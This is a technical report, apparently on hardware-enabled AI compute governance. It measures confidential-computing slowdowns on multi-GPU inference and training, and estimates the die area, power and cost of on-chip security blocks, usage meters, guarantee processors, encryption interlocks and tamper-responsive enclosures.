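Answer length had a larger effect than the number of GPUs. On eight GPUs the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers, 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. During prefill the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once and must wait for the link. During decode they exchange results for only one token per request, and most of the time goes to reading the model from memory. Prefill takes a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

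Most of those figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The same combination of prompt, answer and load gave a loss of 1.1% in the answer-length test and 4.8% in a test of different loads. The result from repeated runs, about 3%, lies between the two. The fall from 14% to low single digits is too large to be noise of that size.

Tests at different loads separate the fixed delay from the delay per byte. With Asad and Grunseid's patched server, the loss was near zero for one to eight simultaneous requests and rose to 5.4% at 64 and 128. The patches had removed most of the fixed delay, so the remaining delay grew with the traffic. Verma and Drean found a smaller slowdown at higher load when they served Kimi K2.6 with unadapted vLLM on eight B300s. The time between tokens grew by 118% for a single request and 49% for 32 requests with longer prompts, because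 a busier server spread the fixed delays over more work.

Splitting a model across more GPUs also increased the throughput loss on vLLM. With one request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. A model with 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer runs 120 all-reduces per decode step, so a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds to every step.

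Asad and Grunseid recommend expert and data parallelism over tensor parallelism for long prompts, but their evidence is weaker here. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% with some tensor parallelism and fell from 11.1% to 1.9% without it. The first test used MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs and the second used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight, in a different number format, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the form of parallelism differed. Their eight-GPU test of MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism showed no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

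NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on B300s, in the same range as the patched B200 results. But its baseline ran with SGLang's symmetric-memory option turned off. That option is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the baseline may be too low and the real loss larger.

### Training on eight GPUs

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Both involve long stretches of arithmetic that confidential-computing mode barely slows. But GPUs also exchange far more data during training than when generating text. Two teams have published results from real encrypted hardware.

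Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s. A dense model, which uses all of its 41 billion parameters for every token, took 13.95 seconds per step with the mode off and 15.8 seconds with it on, a time ratio of 1.13. They ran this test in bf16, a 16-bit number format. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters went from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds per step, a ratio of 1.11. This result is evidence against their general remark that expert parallelism adds essentially no overhead.

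They then repeated the dense run in FP8, an 8-bit format that usually speeds up arithmetic. Step time rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, a ratio of 1.24. The paper's headline figure of "10 to 13%" excludes this run. One summary table carries the label bf16, but elsewhere the paper gives the range for eight-GPU training in general. The range also mixes time ratios with throughput losses, and a time ratio of 1.13 is a throughput loss of 11.7%.

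| Measured by | GPUs | Training run | Time ratio | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43B mixture of experts | 1.11 | 10.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, bf16 | 1.13 | 11.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, FP8 | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 | 21.0% |
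| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | 29.7% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | 32.3% |

The FP8 run could arguably be left out, because FP8 was slower than bf16 on this machine whether the mode was on or off. An owner would have chosen bf16 anyway and lost 11.7%. But developers adopt FP8 because it is faster when well tuned, and Asad and Grunseid did not test a well-tuned setup. They attribute FP8's larger loss to the same traffic taking up more of a shorter step, but the FP8 step was longer with the mode off, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95 for bf16.

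Lost bandwidth cannot fully explain the FP8 result either. Even if the GPUs did nothing but wait for all-reduces, the measured fall from 185 to 156 GB/s would make a step take only 1.19 times as long. It could explain the bf16 result if the GPUs spent about 70% of the step waiting for the link, which is possible but high. Fixed delays on each exchange, slower commands and the loss of multicast probably contribute to both slowdowns. The paper calls the training slowdown "entirely encrypted collective communication" and a hardware floor. If part of it comes from firmware and software, NVIDIA or its customers may be able to reduce it.

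Verma and Drean measured larger losses in fine-tuning, which adapts a model that someone has already trained. The percentage loss is largest for LoRA, the least computationally demanding method, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step, but the CPU still has to issue most of the same commands and coordinate the GPUs, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

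The two teams used different models and training software, so nobody can yet say why their results differ. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, a library built for large training runs, and their training steps for dense models lasted about 14 seconds or more, long enough that fixed delays would add little in proportion. Verma and Drean made one run in each mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. Full fine-tuning lost almost as much speed on the H200s, whose links carry unencrypted data, as on the B300s. The models differed, but the similar losses again suggest that much of the slowdown arises outside the link.

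As with the serving figures, no independent group has confirmed either company's results. For now, a slowdown of 10% to 20% is a reasonable planning range for a large, well-tuned training run on one eight-GPU machine. If a governance scheme also covered small fine-tuning jobs, the expected slowdown would be nearer 30% with present software.

### The 2025 estimate of a forty-fold slowdown

Some accounts of confidential training include much larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported that confidential training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as non-confidential ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, they took about 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

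These results come from an emulation, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs. Lee and colleagues wrote their own programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the data on the GPUs' ordinary cores. They checked the emulation against the real confidential mode on one H100, where training times for the language models differed by an average of 1.3%. But a single GPU has no gradients to exchange, so this check could not validate the part of the emulation that produced the slowdown.

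The data parallelism tests covered six models: two sizes each of ResNet (an image classifier), BERT and GPT-2. On four GPUs, the time ratio ranged from 3.29 for the smaller ResNet to 42.36 for the smaller GPT-2, slightly above the paper's stated maximum. The average of 8.68 is probably a geometric mean, because the two GPT-2 results alone would push an ordinary average of the six models above 14.

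The mechanism is the repeated encryption of many small messages. Training software normally starts sending gradients before the backward pass ends, in order to hide the transfer behind arithmetic. It therefore splits the gradients among k separate all-reduces. In each one, every GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at each stage of the ring:

encryptions and decryptions per GPU per step = 4 × k × (N − 1)

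The smaller ResNet needs five all-reduces per step, or 60 operations on four GPUs, while GPT-2-XL needs 142, or 1,704 operations. Memory limits also forced Lee and colleagues to train GPT-2 on one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs did little arithmetic relative to the number of these operations.

Sending fewer, larger messages removed most of the slowdown. Raising the message size setting from its default to 400 megabytes cut the time ratio for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs from 41.6 to 3.03. On two GPUs, the ratio fell to 1.62. Fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the model's weights among the GPUs, gave a ratio of only 1.21 on two GPUs.

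Lee and colleagues' results differ from the B200 results mainly because the B200 encrypts with dedicated circuits instead of software on the GPU's cores, although the models and forms of parallelism also differ. *GPU Confidential Computing* mistakenly treats the 41-fold slowdown as a measurement of the hardware and tries to reproduce it by assuming that gradients move at 4 GB/s, NVIDIA's figure for encryption by the CPU. The measured all-reduce on encrypted B200s runs at 156 GB/s. Lee and colleagues' figures are more useful as a warning about retrofits. If a regulator wanted encrypted links on chips that lack the circuits, software could encrypt them, but training might take several times as long.

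### Beyond one machine

Public measurements of confidential training appear to stop at eight GPUs in one machine. This is the largest gap in the performance evidence, because the training runs that regulators most want to verify use thousands of machines. O'Gara and colleagues put a leading cluster at 100,000 H100s, which would be about 12,500 eight-GPU servers.

GPUs in different machines normally exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Confidential-computing mode blocked RDMA on Asad and Grunseid's machine. Data would instead have to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU, passing through the slow encrypted bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that path. Lee and colleagues also expect encryption by the CPU to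 become the main bottleneck once training spreads across machines.

A rough calculation suggests that the slowdown between machines could exceed the slowdown within them. The gradients of the 41-billion-parameter model occupy 82 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. If the eight GPUs in each machine divide them equally, each GPU has about 10 gigabytes to synchronise with its counterparts in other machines, and in a large ring it would send about 20 gigabytes per step. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU at about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another. Sending the data would take two to six seconds at those rates, compared with 15.8 seconds for the whole step on one machine. Training software could overlap some of that time with computation, and sending the data would take some time even without encryption.

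NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls the system the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and lists the new NVLink's bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack but provides no measurements. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), Google's planned Rubin system can join up to 80,000 GPUs on one site, which would take more than 1,100 racks. Traffic between those racks would rely on the network.

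The most likely remedy is a standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the CPU's security software checks a device's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the confidential VM. If the VM accepts the device, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link, which would remove the bounce buffer. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, RDMA could also work inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that their system did not yet have the hardware and driver support.

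Linux, which most AI servers run, is gaining support in stages. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to add the first stage to the kernel, covers link encryption and leaves the full TDISP process for later. The kernel's maintainers merged it on 6 December 2025, according to an automated notice on their mailing list. In March 2026 Xu of Intel submitted equivalent link encryption for Intel's confidential VMs, the type used in both Blackwell training studies. Work for AMD processors is further along. Kardashevskiy's (2026) February patches belong to the second of four planned phases, in which the VM can lock and accept a device. Direct access to private memory, which would bring the speed gain, comes in the third phase.

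## Estimates of die area and power for new on-chip logic

No accelerator yet has security blocks or tamper-resistant usage meters, so their die area has to be estimated, unlike the overhead of confidential-computing mode, which already exists and can be measured. Most estimates fall between 0.5% and 4% of the die. At that size, the added silicon would probably cost between two dollars and a few tens of dollars per accelerator. The effect on speed could cost much more, and area estimates do not capture it.

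### How designers estimate area before a chip exists

The quickest way to make an estimate is to count transistors. A designer finds published circuits that do similar jobs and adds up their sizes in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a simple two-input logic gate, which normally has four transistors. This method needs no new design work, but it doesn't account for how the circuits would fit together on a real chip.

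Simulation runs a software model of the chip one clock cycle at a time. It is mainly used to predict speed, but the designer must also specify which counters and buffers the new feature needs, so estimating the amount of added logic involves less guesswork. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the added logic in its design at under about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

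Synthesis gives a more reliable estimate. Software translates a full description of the circuit into cells from a particular manufacturing process and adds up their areas. The total includes every gate but not the extra space for wiring, which is known only after the designer lays out the cells. A designer can also load the circuit onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with rewirable logic. This shows that the design works, but FPGAs build gates so differently from ordinary chips that the circuit's area on an ordinary chip remains an estimate.

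Engineers can determine the die area and power of new logic conclusively only from a finished chip. Ansari notes that on-chip governance mechanisms lack even working prototypes, so the best available evidence comes from circuits built for other purposes.

### The security-block estimate

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of security blocks in each accelerator. It gives the most widely repeated figure, an estimate that 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

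Each block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns the signature as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then raises its allowance. Every operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, so adding blocks makes the scheme more secure but increases its area.

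Signature checking dominates the size of a block. Petrie takes a figure of about 9,000 gates for it from earlier research and treats the random number generator and the controlled logic as small additions:

9,000 gates × 4 transistors = 36,000, rounded up to 40,000 per block

40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

The arithmetic is correct, but the 9,000 gates do not cover everything needed to check a signature. The figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, by Wenger and Hutter, which describes a processor of 8,958 gate equivalents that performs point multiplication, the main mathematical operation in this type of signature. Checking a signature takes two point multiplications, plus hashing and some further arithmetic.

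Wenger and Hutter also synthesised two versions of full signature checking in a 130-nanometre process, in *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011). Point multiplication alone took 9,301 or 11,579 gate equivalents, depending on the type of arithmetic, and full signature checking took 16,618 or 15,747. Much of the increase came from memory. In the smaller complete version, the stored program and working memory made up about three-quarters of the area.

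Those circuits are also too weak for a modern licensing scheme. Breaking a signature on an n-bit curve takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 2^81 for the 163-bit curve behind the 9,000-gate figure and about 2^96 for a 192-bit curve. Current systems commonly use 256-bit curves, which take about 2^128 steps to break. Longer numbers need more memory and longer programs. If the whole 192-bit circuit grew with the square of the key length, it would reach about 28,000 gates at 256 bits, though this probably overstates the growth.

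| Signature-checking circuit | Transistors per block | Share of an H100's transistors, 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's estimate | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| Full check, 192-bit prime-field curve | 63,000 | 0.8% |
| Full check, 191-bit binary-field curve | 66,000 | 0.8% |
| Full check, 256-bit curve (scaled up) | 112,000 | 1.4% |

Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip, but some kinds could be larger. A block that uses no cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently changes. Petrie gives no area for this memory or for the circuits that supply the voltage. Quantum-resistant blocks would need different signature methods, which generally use longer keys.

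The number of blocks is just as uncertain. The area estimate assumes 10,000 per chip, but Petrie's calculation of how many licences the authority would issue assumes 1,000. With 1,000 blocks, even the 256-bit version would use only 0.14% of the transistors. Nobody has shown how many blocks the scheme needs to be secure.

### What a transistor count leaves out

A share of the transistors is not the same as a share of the area. The H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, but that average includes tightly packed memory as well as sparser logic and connections to the outside. The conversion is:

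share of area = share of transistors × (average density of the chip / density of the new logic)

If the security blocks had half the chip's average transistor density, Petrie's 0.5% of the transistors would take up 1% of the area, and the 256-bit version 2.8%. Low density is plausible because the blocks are small and scattered. Each needs its own clock and power connections, and wires to carry random numbers out and licences in.

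Timing could matter more than area. The logic between two flip-flops has to finish within one clock cycle, so the slowest path limits the speed of the chip. At 2 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 500 picoseconds. A security check that added 5 picoseconds to the slowest path would cut the clock speed by about 1%, which would reduce rental income from the reference accelerator by about $260 a year. Petrie proposes placing the blocks where signals arrive well before the cycle ends, for example in a switch that directs data left or right. He concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design.

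Factory testing requires more circuits. Manufacturers normally link a chip's flip-flops into long chains so that test equipment can set and read them. An attacker could use these chains to change a block's allowance, so the designer would have to lock them after testing. The blocks also start with no allowance, so the factory would need either a licence for each chip or a test mode that bypasses the check, and that mode would be an obvious target for attackers.

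Faults are a separate problem because the chip depends on so many blocks. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently (an invented rate, for illustration), about 1% of chips would contain a failed block. If each of those failures happened after sale and disabled a $30,000 accelerator, the expected loss would be about $300 per chip. NVIDIA could reduce the loss by building in spare units, as it already does on the H100, but spares would not help much if the failed block controlled a part shared by the whole chip. Petrie expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep this risk manageable.

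Power is a smaller concern. Wenger and Hutter's complete 192-bit circuit used about 57 microjoules to check one signature. If all 10,000 blocks each checked two signatures a day, they would use about 1.1 joules in total, whereas an H100 running at 700 watts uses about 60 million joules a day. A 256-bit check would use several times as much energy, but the total would still be negligible.

The blocks would draw more power from leakage, the small current that transistors pass even when idle, and from updating their allowances as the chip works. On the cautious assumption that they draw power in proportion to their 0.5% share of the transistors, they would use 3.5 watts. This would cost about $3 a year at an assumed electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

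### An encryption core that is too small to be real

Petrie's alternative block uses symmetric encryption, in which the chip and the licensing authority share a secret key. He states that a core for AES, the standard symmetric cipher, takes up 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process, including protection against side-channel attacks. Those attacks extract a key by measuring power use or other physical signals.

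Petrie's figure of 20 square micrometres is implausibly small. Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), but its abstract gives only a relative saving, at least 55% less area than the best comparable design. Lan, an engineer at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research, describes an AES accelerator that her team fabricated in a 40-nanometre process. It occupies 1,800 square micrometres, an area she presents as tiny but which is 90 times Petrie's figure. The chip needs 269 flip-flops just to hold its data, while 20 square micrometres could fit at most a few dozen gates.

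The mistake does not overturn Petrie's conclusion that encryption blocks would be small. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an AES core from 2,400 gate equivalents, the smallest they knew of at the time. At four transistors per gate, 10,000 such cores would use 96 million transistors, or 0.12% of the transistors in an H100.

That core has no side-channel protection and uses a 128-bit key instead of the 256-bit key in Petrie's design. If adding the protection and the longer key tripled its size, 10,000 blocks would take 0.36% of the transistors. Petrie's claim that tens of thousands would fit in less than 1% of the die would then hold for 20,000 blocks but not for 30,000.

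### What the area costs

Chipmakers pay for processed wafers, so the cost of extra area depends on the price of a wafer and the number of dies cut from it. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation that allows for partial dies at the edge is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

This gives about 63 dies per wafer for the H100, whose die measures 814 mm². Foundries do not publish their prices, so the calculation below assumes a round $20,000 per wafer. Each working die then costs about $317 if every die works, and twice that if half do. These costs are proportional to the wafer price.

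| Share of die | Area | Silicon cost if all dies work | Silicon cost if half work | Yearly rental income lost if throughput falls by the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 mm² | $1.60 | $3.20 | $131 |
| 2% | 16 mm² | $6.30 | $12.70 | $526 |
| 5% | 41 mm² | $15.90 | $31.70 | $1,314 |

Even at 5%, the silicon costs about a thousandth of the accelerator's $30,000 price, so an error of two or three times in Petrie's transistor count would make little difference to the manufacturing cost. Designing and verifying the new logic is a separate cost that has no simple relationship to its area.

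The last column matters when the designer cannot make the die bigger. Chipmaking equipment prints each die within a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², and the H100 could grow by only about 5% before reaching that limit. A designer who has already used the whole field must remove something else to make room for governance logic. If the designer removes processing units, the owner loses throughput every year the chip is in use, whereas a larger die would be a one-time expense.

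The rental losses in the table are probably high estimates. The designer might remove spare units or some cache memory instead, and many workloads spend more time waiting for memory than doing arithmetic. But a 0.5% drop in throughput would cost far more over the accelerator's life than the silicon for the security blocks.

### Estimates from synthesis and a prototype

The closest synthesised comparison addresses a different kind of threat. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware designed to detect bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a model by changing a few bits of its stored weights. Counters inside the accelerator record what happens in each layer of the model, and a small machine-learning circuit checks for abnormal patterns.

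Parts of the design resemble a usage meter, with counters that can track the number of arithmetic operations in each layer and a controller that selects which counters to use for a given workload. Synthesised in a 28-nanometre process, the monitoring hardware added less than 4% to the area and less than 3% to energy use. It also made inference take about 10% longer, or about 6% in a lighter setting.

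On the H100, 4% of the die area would be about 33 mm², or about $13 of silicon at the assumed wafer price. The additional energy would cost about $18 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But if each request took 10% longer and throughput fell by the full 9.1%, the owner would lose about $2,400 a year in rental income. The loss would be smaller if the accelerator could start the next request while the monitor finished checking the last one.

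These percentages do not transfer directly to a data-centre GPU. Rahaman and colleagues aim the design at small devices, where a circuit of a given size takes up a larger share of the chip. A meter that only counted operations could also be smaller and faster, because it would not need to analyse each layer's outputs or repair corrupted weights. But a governance meter would need extra protection against the owner, which these percentages do not include because BARE-AI protects the owner's model from an outside attacker.

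An earlier paper, *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi et al., 2022), presents a smartphone design that runs sensitive programs, such as banking or medical ones, on processors separate from the main one. The prototype adds seven sections, each with its own small processor and memory. Two run sensitive programs, four control input and output devices, and one manages resources. Simple hardware mailboxes carry messages between sections and can give one program exclusive use of a device for a fixed time.

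Yao and colleagues estimate that the added hardware would take up 1–2% of the area of a modern phone chip. They could only estimate the area because they built the system on a board combining a standard processor with an FPGA. Their figure is better grounded than Petrie's estimate because they had a complete working system, including the memory and communication circuits that a simple count can miss. Ordinary programs ran as fast as on a conventional machine because they had the powerful main processor to themselves.

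The same logic would take up a smaller share of an H100, which is much larger than a phone chip. But isolated processors, unlike security blocks, do not control thousands of points inside the accelerator's arithmetic units, though they can protect a program that records usage or checks licences. An owner who could disconnect the isolated section might be able to keep using the rest of the chip.

A chip usually needs only one such section for security. Even if it were a thousand times the size of Petrie's block, with 40 million transistors, it would contain only 0.05% as many transistors as an H100. Outside engineers could test the area estimate by synthesising a similar component from public designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which provide the secure core that stores keys and checks firmware.

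### Reusing counters and controllers already on the chip

Reusing existing hardware avoids most of the added die area. A regulator could ask for signed readings from the H100's existing counters without any new logic on the die. According to Ansari, these counters also cover instructions and power consumption. Enforcing a limit would take slightly more logic, for circuits that compare the count with the maximum in the chip's licence and stop the chip when it reaches that number.

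Firmware-based mechanisms need little extra die area or power, but their protection is weak because an owner who could alter the firmware might reset a counter or report a false reading. Attestation at start-up would detect altered firmware, but not a flaw in approved firmware or a later physical attack.

Detailed readings could also reveal something about the customer's workload, as could the event timers if confidential-computing mode did not turn them off. A metering scheme might avoid this by reporting only totals over long periods.

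Existing controllers could also do some of the work for stronger mechanisms. Petrie suggests that the small processors already on NVIDIA's chips could collect random numbers from the security blocks and distribute the licences. Those processors would not need special protection for this, because if an attacker changed a message, the security block would reject the licence and the block's allowance would eventually run out.

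Petrie has also proposed a version that uses only firmware and the chip's existing security hardware. He considers it the fastest way to introduce a hardware-backed off-switch, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component instead of thousands. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and separate guarantee processors in protected enclosures where the verifier needs stronger assurance.

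## Separate processors and tamper-protected enclosures

A guarantee processor inside a protected enclosure would let a verifier check how an owner uses an accelerator without trusting the accelerator's own circuits. The flexHEG papers describe the parts in detail but do not price them. By a rough estimate, they would cost between 0.2% and 10% of the price of an H100. The owner could lose at least that much again over several years because technicians cannot easily repair sealed hardware.

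### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing the guarantee processor between the accelerator and everything outside it. The processor reads the instructions and data that go in and out, encrypts and signs whatever leaves, and keeps a record of the computation behind each result. Processors in different enclosures exchange these records, so they can together certify that training a model took less than a set amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

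The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its tamper response wipes the secret keys and, optionally, disables the accelerator. The circuit that triggers it is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set off the response remotely.

The original plan would have cost less to run than the current one. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) described hardware that would enforce rules without human inspections or a register of chips, and gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for prototypes. Petrie and colleagues now consider occasional inspections practically necessary for early versions, and inspectors need a register of who owns each device and where it is. Operators might also have to install a firmware update about every three months to keep the accelerator running.

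Petrie and Aarne also want the system to fit standard racks, work with both air and liquid cooling, and either allow regular maintenance or keep working after some of its hardware fails.

### Where the guarantee processor could sit

The cheapest places for the processor are those where it can share hardware that the server already has.

| Place | Data it can reach | Added parts and power | Main drawback |
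|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | The chip's internal state | A little silicon, no extra board | Years of redesign by the chip designer |
| Chiplet beside the die | Traffic routed through the chiplet | A small second die and more complex packaging | Little space, and the same redesign |
| PCIe slot | Accelerator memory, through direct reads | A full card with its own memory and power supply | An attacker may be able to fake the reads |
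| Network card | Traffic to other machines, and memory through direct reads | Extra logic on an existing card | NVLink traffic bypasses it |
| Server control module | Power use, and possibly memory | A replacement module shared by several accelerators | Off the main data path |

Petrie and Aarne give no price or wattage for any of these places, so the table compares them only by the hardware each one needs. A processor on the die would probably cost least per unit but take longest to reach the market. Davidad explained in *flexHEG*, a talk on the design he originated, that the separate chip was meant for a demonstration with a current NVIDIA accelerator. In a future product, the processor could share the accelerator's die.

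The modified network card that Petrie and Aarne prefer would not need an extra slot in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and already has one network card per GPU. However, the GPUs in the rack exchange most of their data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so the card would have to read the GPUs' memory to determine what they had exchanged.

Distrust between states could raise the cost. To guard against hidden backdoors, states could buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same checks on all of them and act on the majority result. This would roughly triple the processor cost, wherever the processors were located.

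### The computing load

The guarantee processor would check a workload by recomputing a random sample of the accelerator's results and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 compute units they count on a Blackwell chip, which implies it would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

The equivalent on the H100 is one of its 132 units. A proportional share is 5.3 watts of the chip's power and 6.2 mm² of the die, or about $2.40 of silicon at the wafer price assumed earlier. These figures hold only if the guarantee processor is as efficient as the GPU. If it used, say, ten times as much energy per operation, the same work would take 53 watts. A practical design would therefore probably need its own circuits for matrix arithmetic.

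A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If the processor rechecks a fraction f of the operations and the owner falsifies k of them:

chance of escaping detection = (1 − f)^k

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten kernels a second, or 864,000 a day. If the owner falsifies one in a thousand, or 864 a day, and the separate processor checks one kernel in 192, the owner has about a 1% chance of escaping detection for a whole day. A processor with a tenth of the power would need ten days to reach the same confidence, which supports Petrie and Aarne's view that a weaker one could be workable. The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict which kernels will be checked or feed the processor false data.

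For a processor outside the package, reading the data is a larger burden than the arithmetic. The H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so one compute unit's share is about 23 gigabytes per second. That is 18% of the capacity of the PCIe connection, which the accelerator also needs for its own work. Storage is a minor burden. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of the kernels would take 10 kilobytes per second, so three months of records would fit in 78 gigabytes of flash memory.

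### The interlock and its encryption load

A processor that only reads memory relies on other components to deliver the data accurately. Petrie and Aarne's stronger design, the interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the data path. In its full form, all data and instructions pass through the interlock, which can record or block them, so the verifier needs to know much less about how the accelerator works internally.

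The interlock would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure, and the amount of work depends on which link it guards. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte for AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and adds a tag to reveal any changes. They compare this with the H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

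| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of the H100's computing power | Same share of 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 3 W |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 24 W |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% | 80 W |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of how much dedicated hardware the interlock would need. They do not measure how much an accelerator would slow down if it encrypted the data itself, because the H100 reaches its peak rate only in matrix multiplication and cannot run AES as matrix multiplication. Dedicated circuits could also use less energy per operation than assumed in the table.

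Modern network cards encrypt up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. This is close to what PCIe traffic requires but only a ninth of what NVLink requires. An interlock for NVLink would therefore need either much faster hardware or the encryption circuits already in Blackwell GPUs. Those circuits reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's copy tests.

Encryption need not add much delay. AES-GCM generates a stream of scrambling bits that does not depend on the data, so the circuit can prepare them in advance and combine them with the data as it arrives. It can send the authentication tag separately, after the data.

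The interlock's records could cause a longer delay. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting computation begins each transfer with a log of every accelerator that may have contributed to the data. They put the log at roughly 30 megabytes for a million accelerators and consider this insignificant compared with transfers of several gigabytes. For 100,000 accelerators, the log would be about 3 megabytes and take 30 microseconds to send at 100 gigabytes per second, which is two to three times the fixed delay that Verma and Drean measured on small exchanges between Blackwell GPUs. Interlocks could shorten the log by summarising groups of accelerators.

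An interlock with too little encryption capacity could instead authenticate just a random sample of the traffic. This would reduce the work in proportion, but the data would no longer be confidential and an attacker might alter some of it unnoticed. With encrypted traffic, network switches would also need their own guarantee processors to add up results in transit.

### Enclosure materials, sensors and batteries

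A basic tamper-evident enclosure could consist of locks, seals and cameras around a whole server. Data centres usually have the cameras already. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some older seals, but they think it would be hard to do this for a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

A tamper-responsive enclosure needs active sensors. One common sensor is a fine conductive mesh embedded in the walls, whose electrical resistance or capacitance changes if someone cuts or drills through it. An anti-tamper radio sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections, although the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite was tested only with metallic probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the power supply. Davidad would also add electromagnetic and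 ultrasonic noise generators to hide any signals that leak out.

The enclosure could disable the accelerator by discharging a capacitor into the chip to burn out its circuits. This is the easiest method to retrofit. Antifuses spread throughout the die would be harder to defeat, but the chip designer would have to include them from the start. A more experimental method is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns intensely when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

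The sensors must also work during shipping and storage, so the enclosure needs a battery. If they drew one milliwatt (an assumed figure) for six months, they would use 4.4 watt-hours. That is about a third of what a phone battery holds, so the battery itself should be cheap.

Some designs can protect stored data without a battery by deriving a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, a technique called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Damage to the enclosure changes these variations and destroys the key. But generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running accelerator.

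### Getting the heat out

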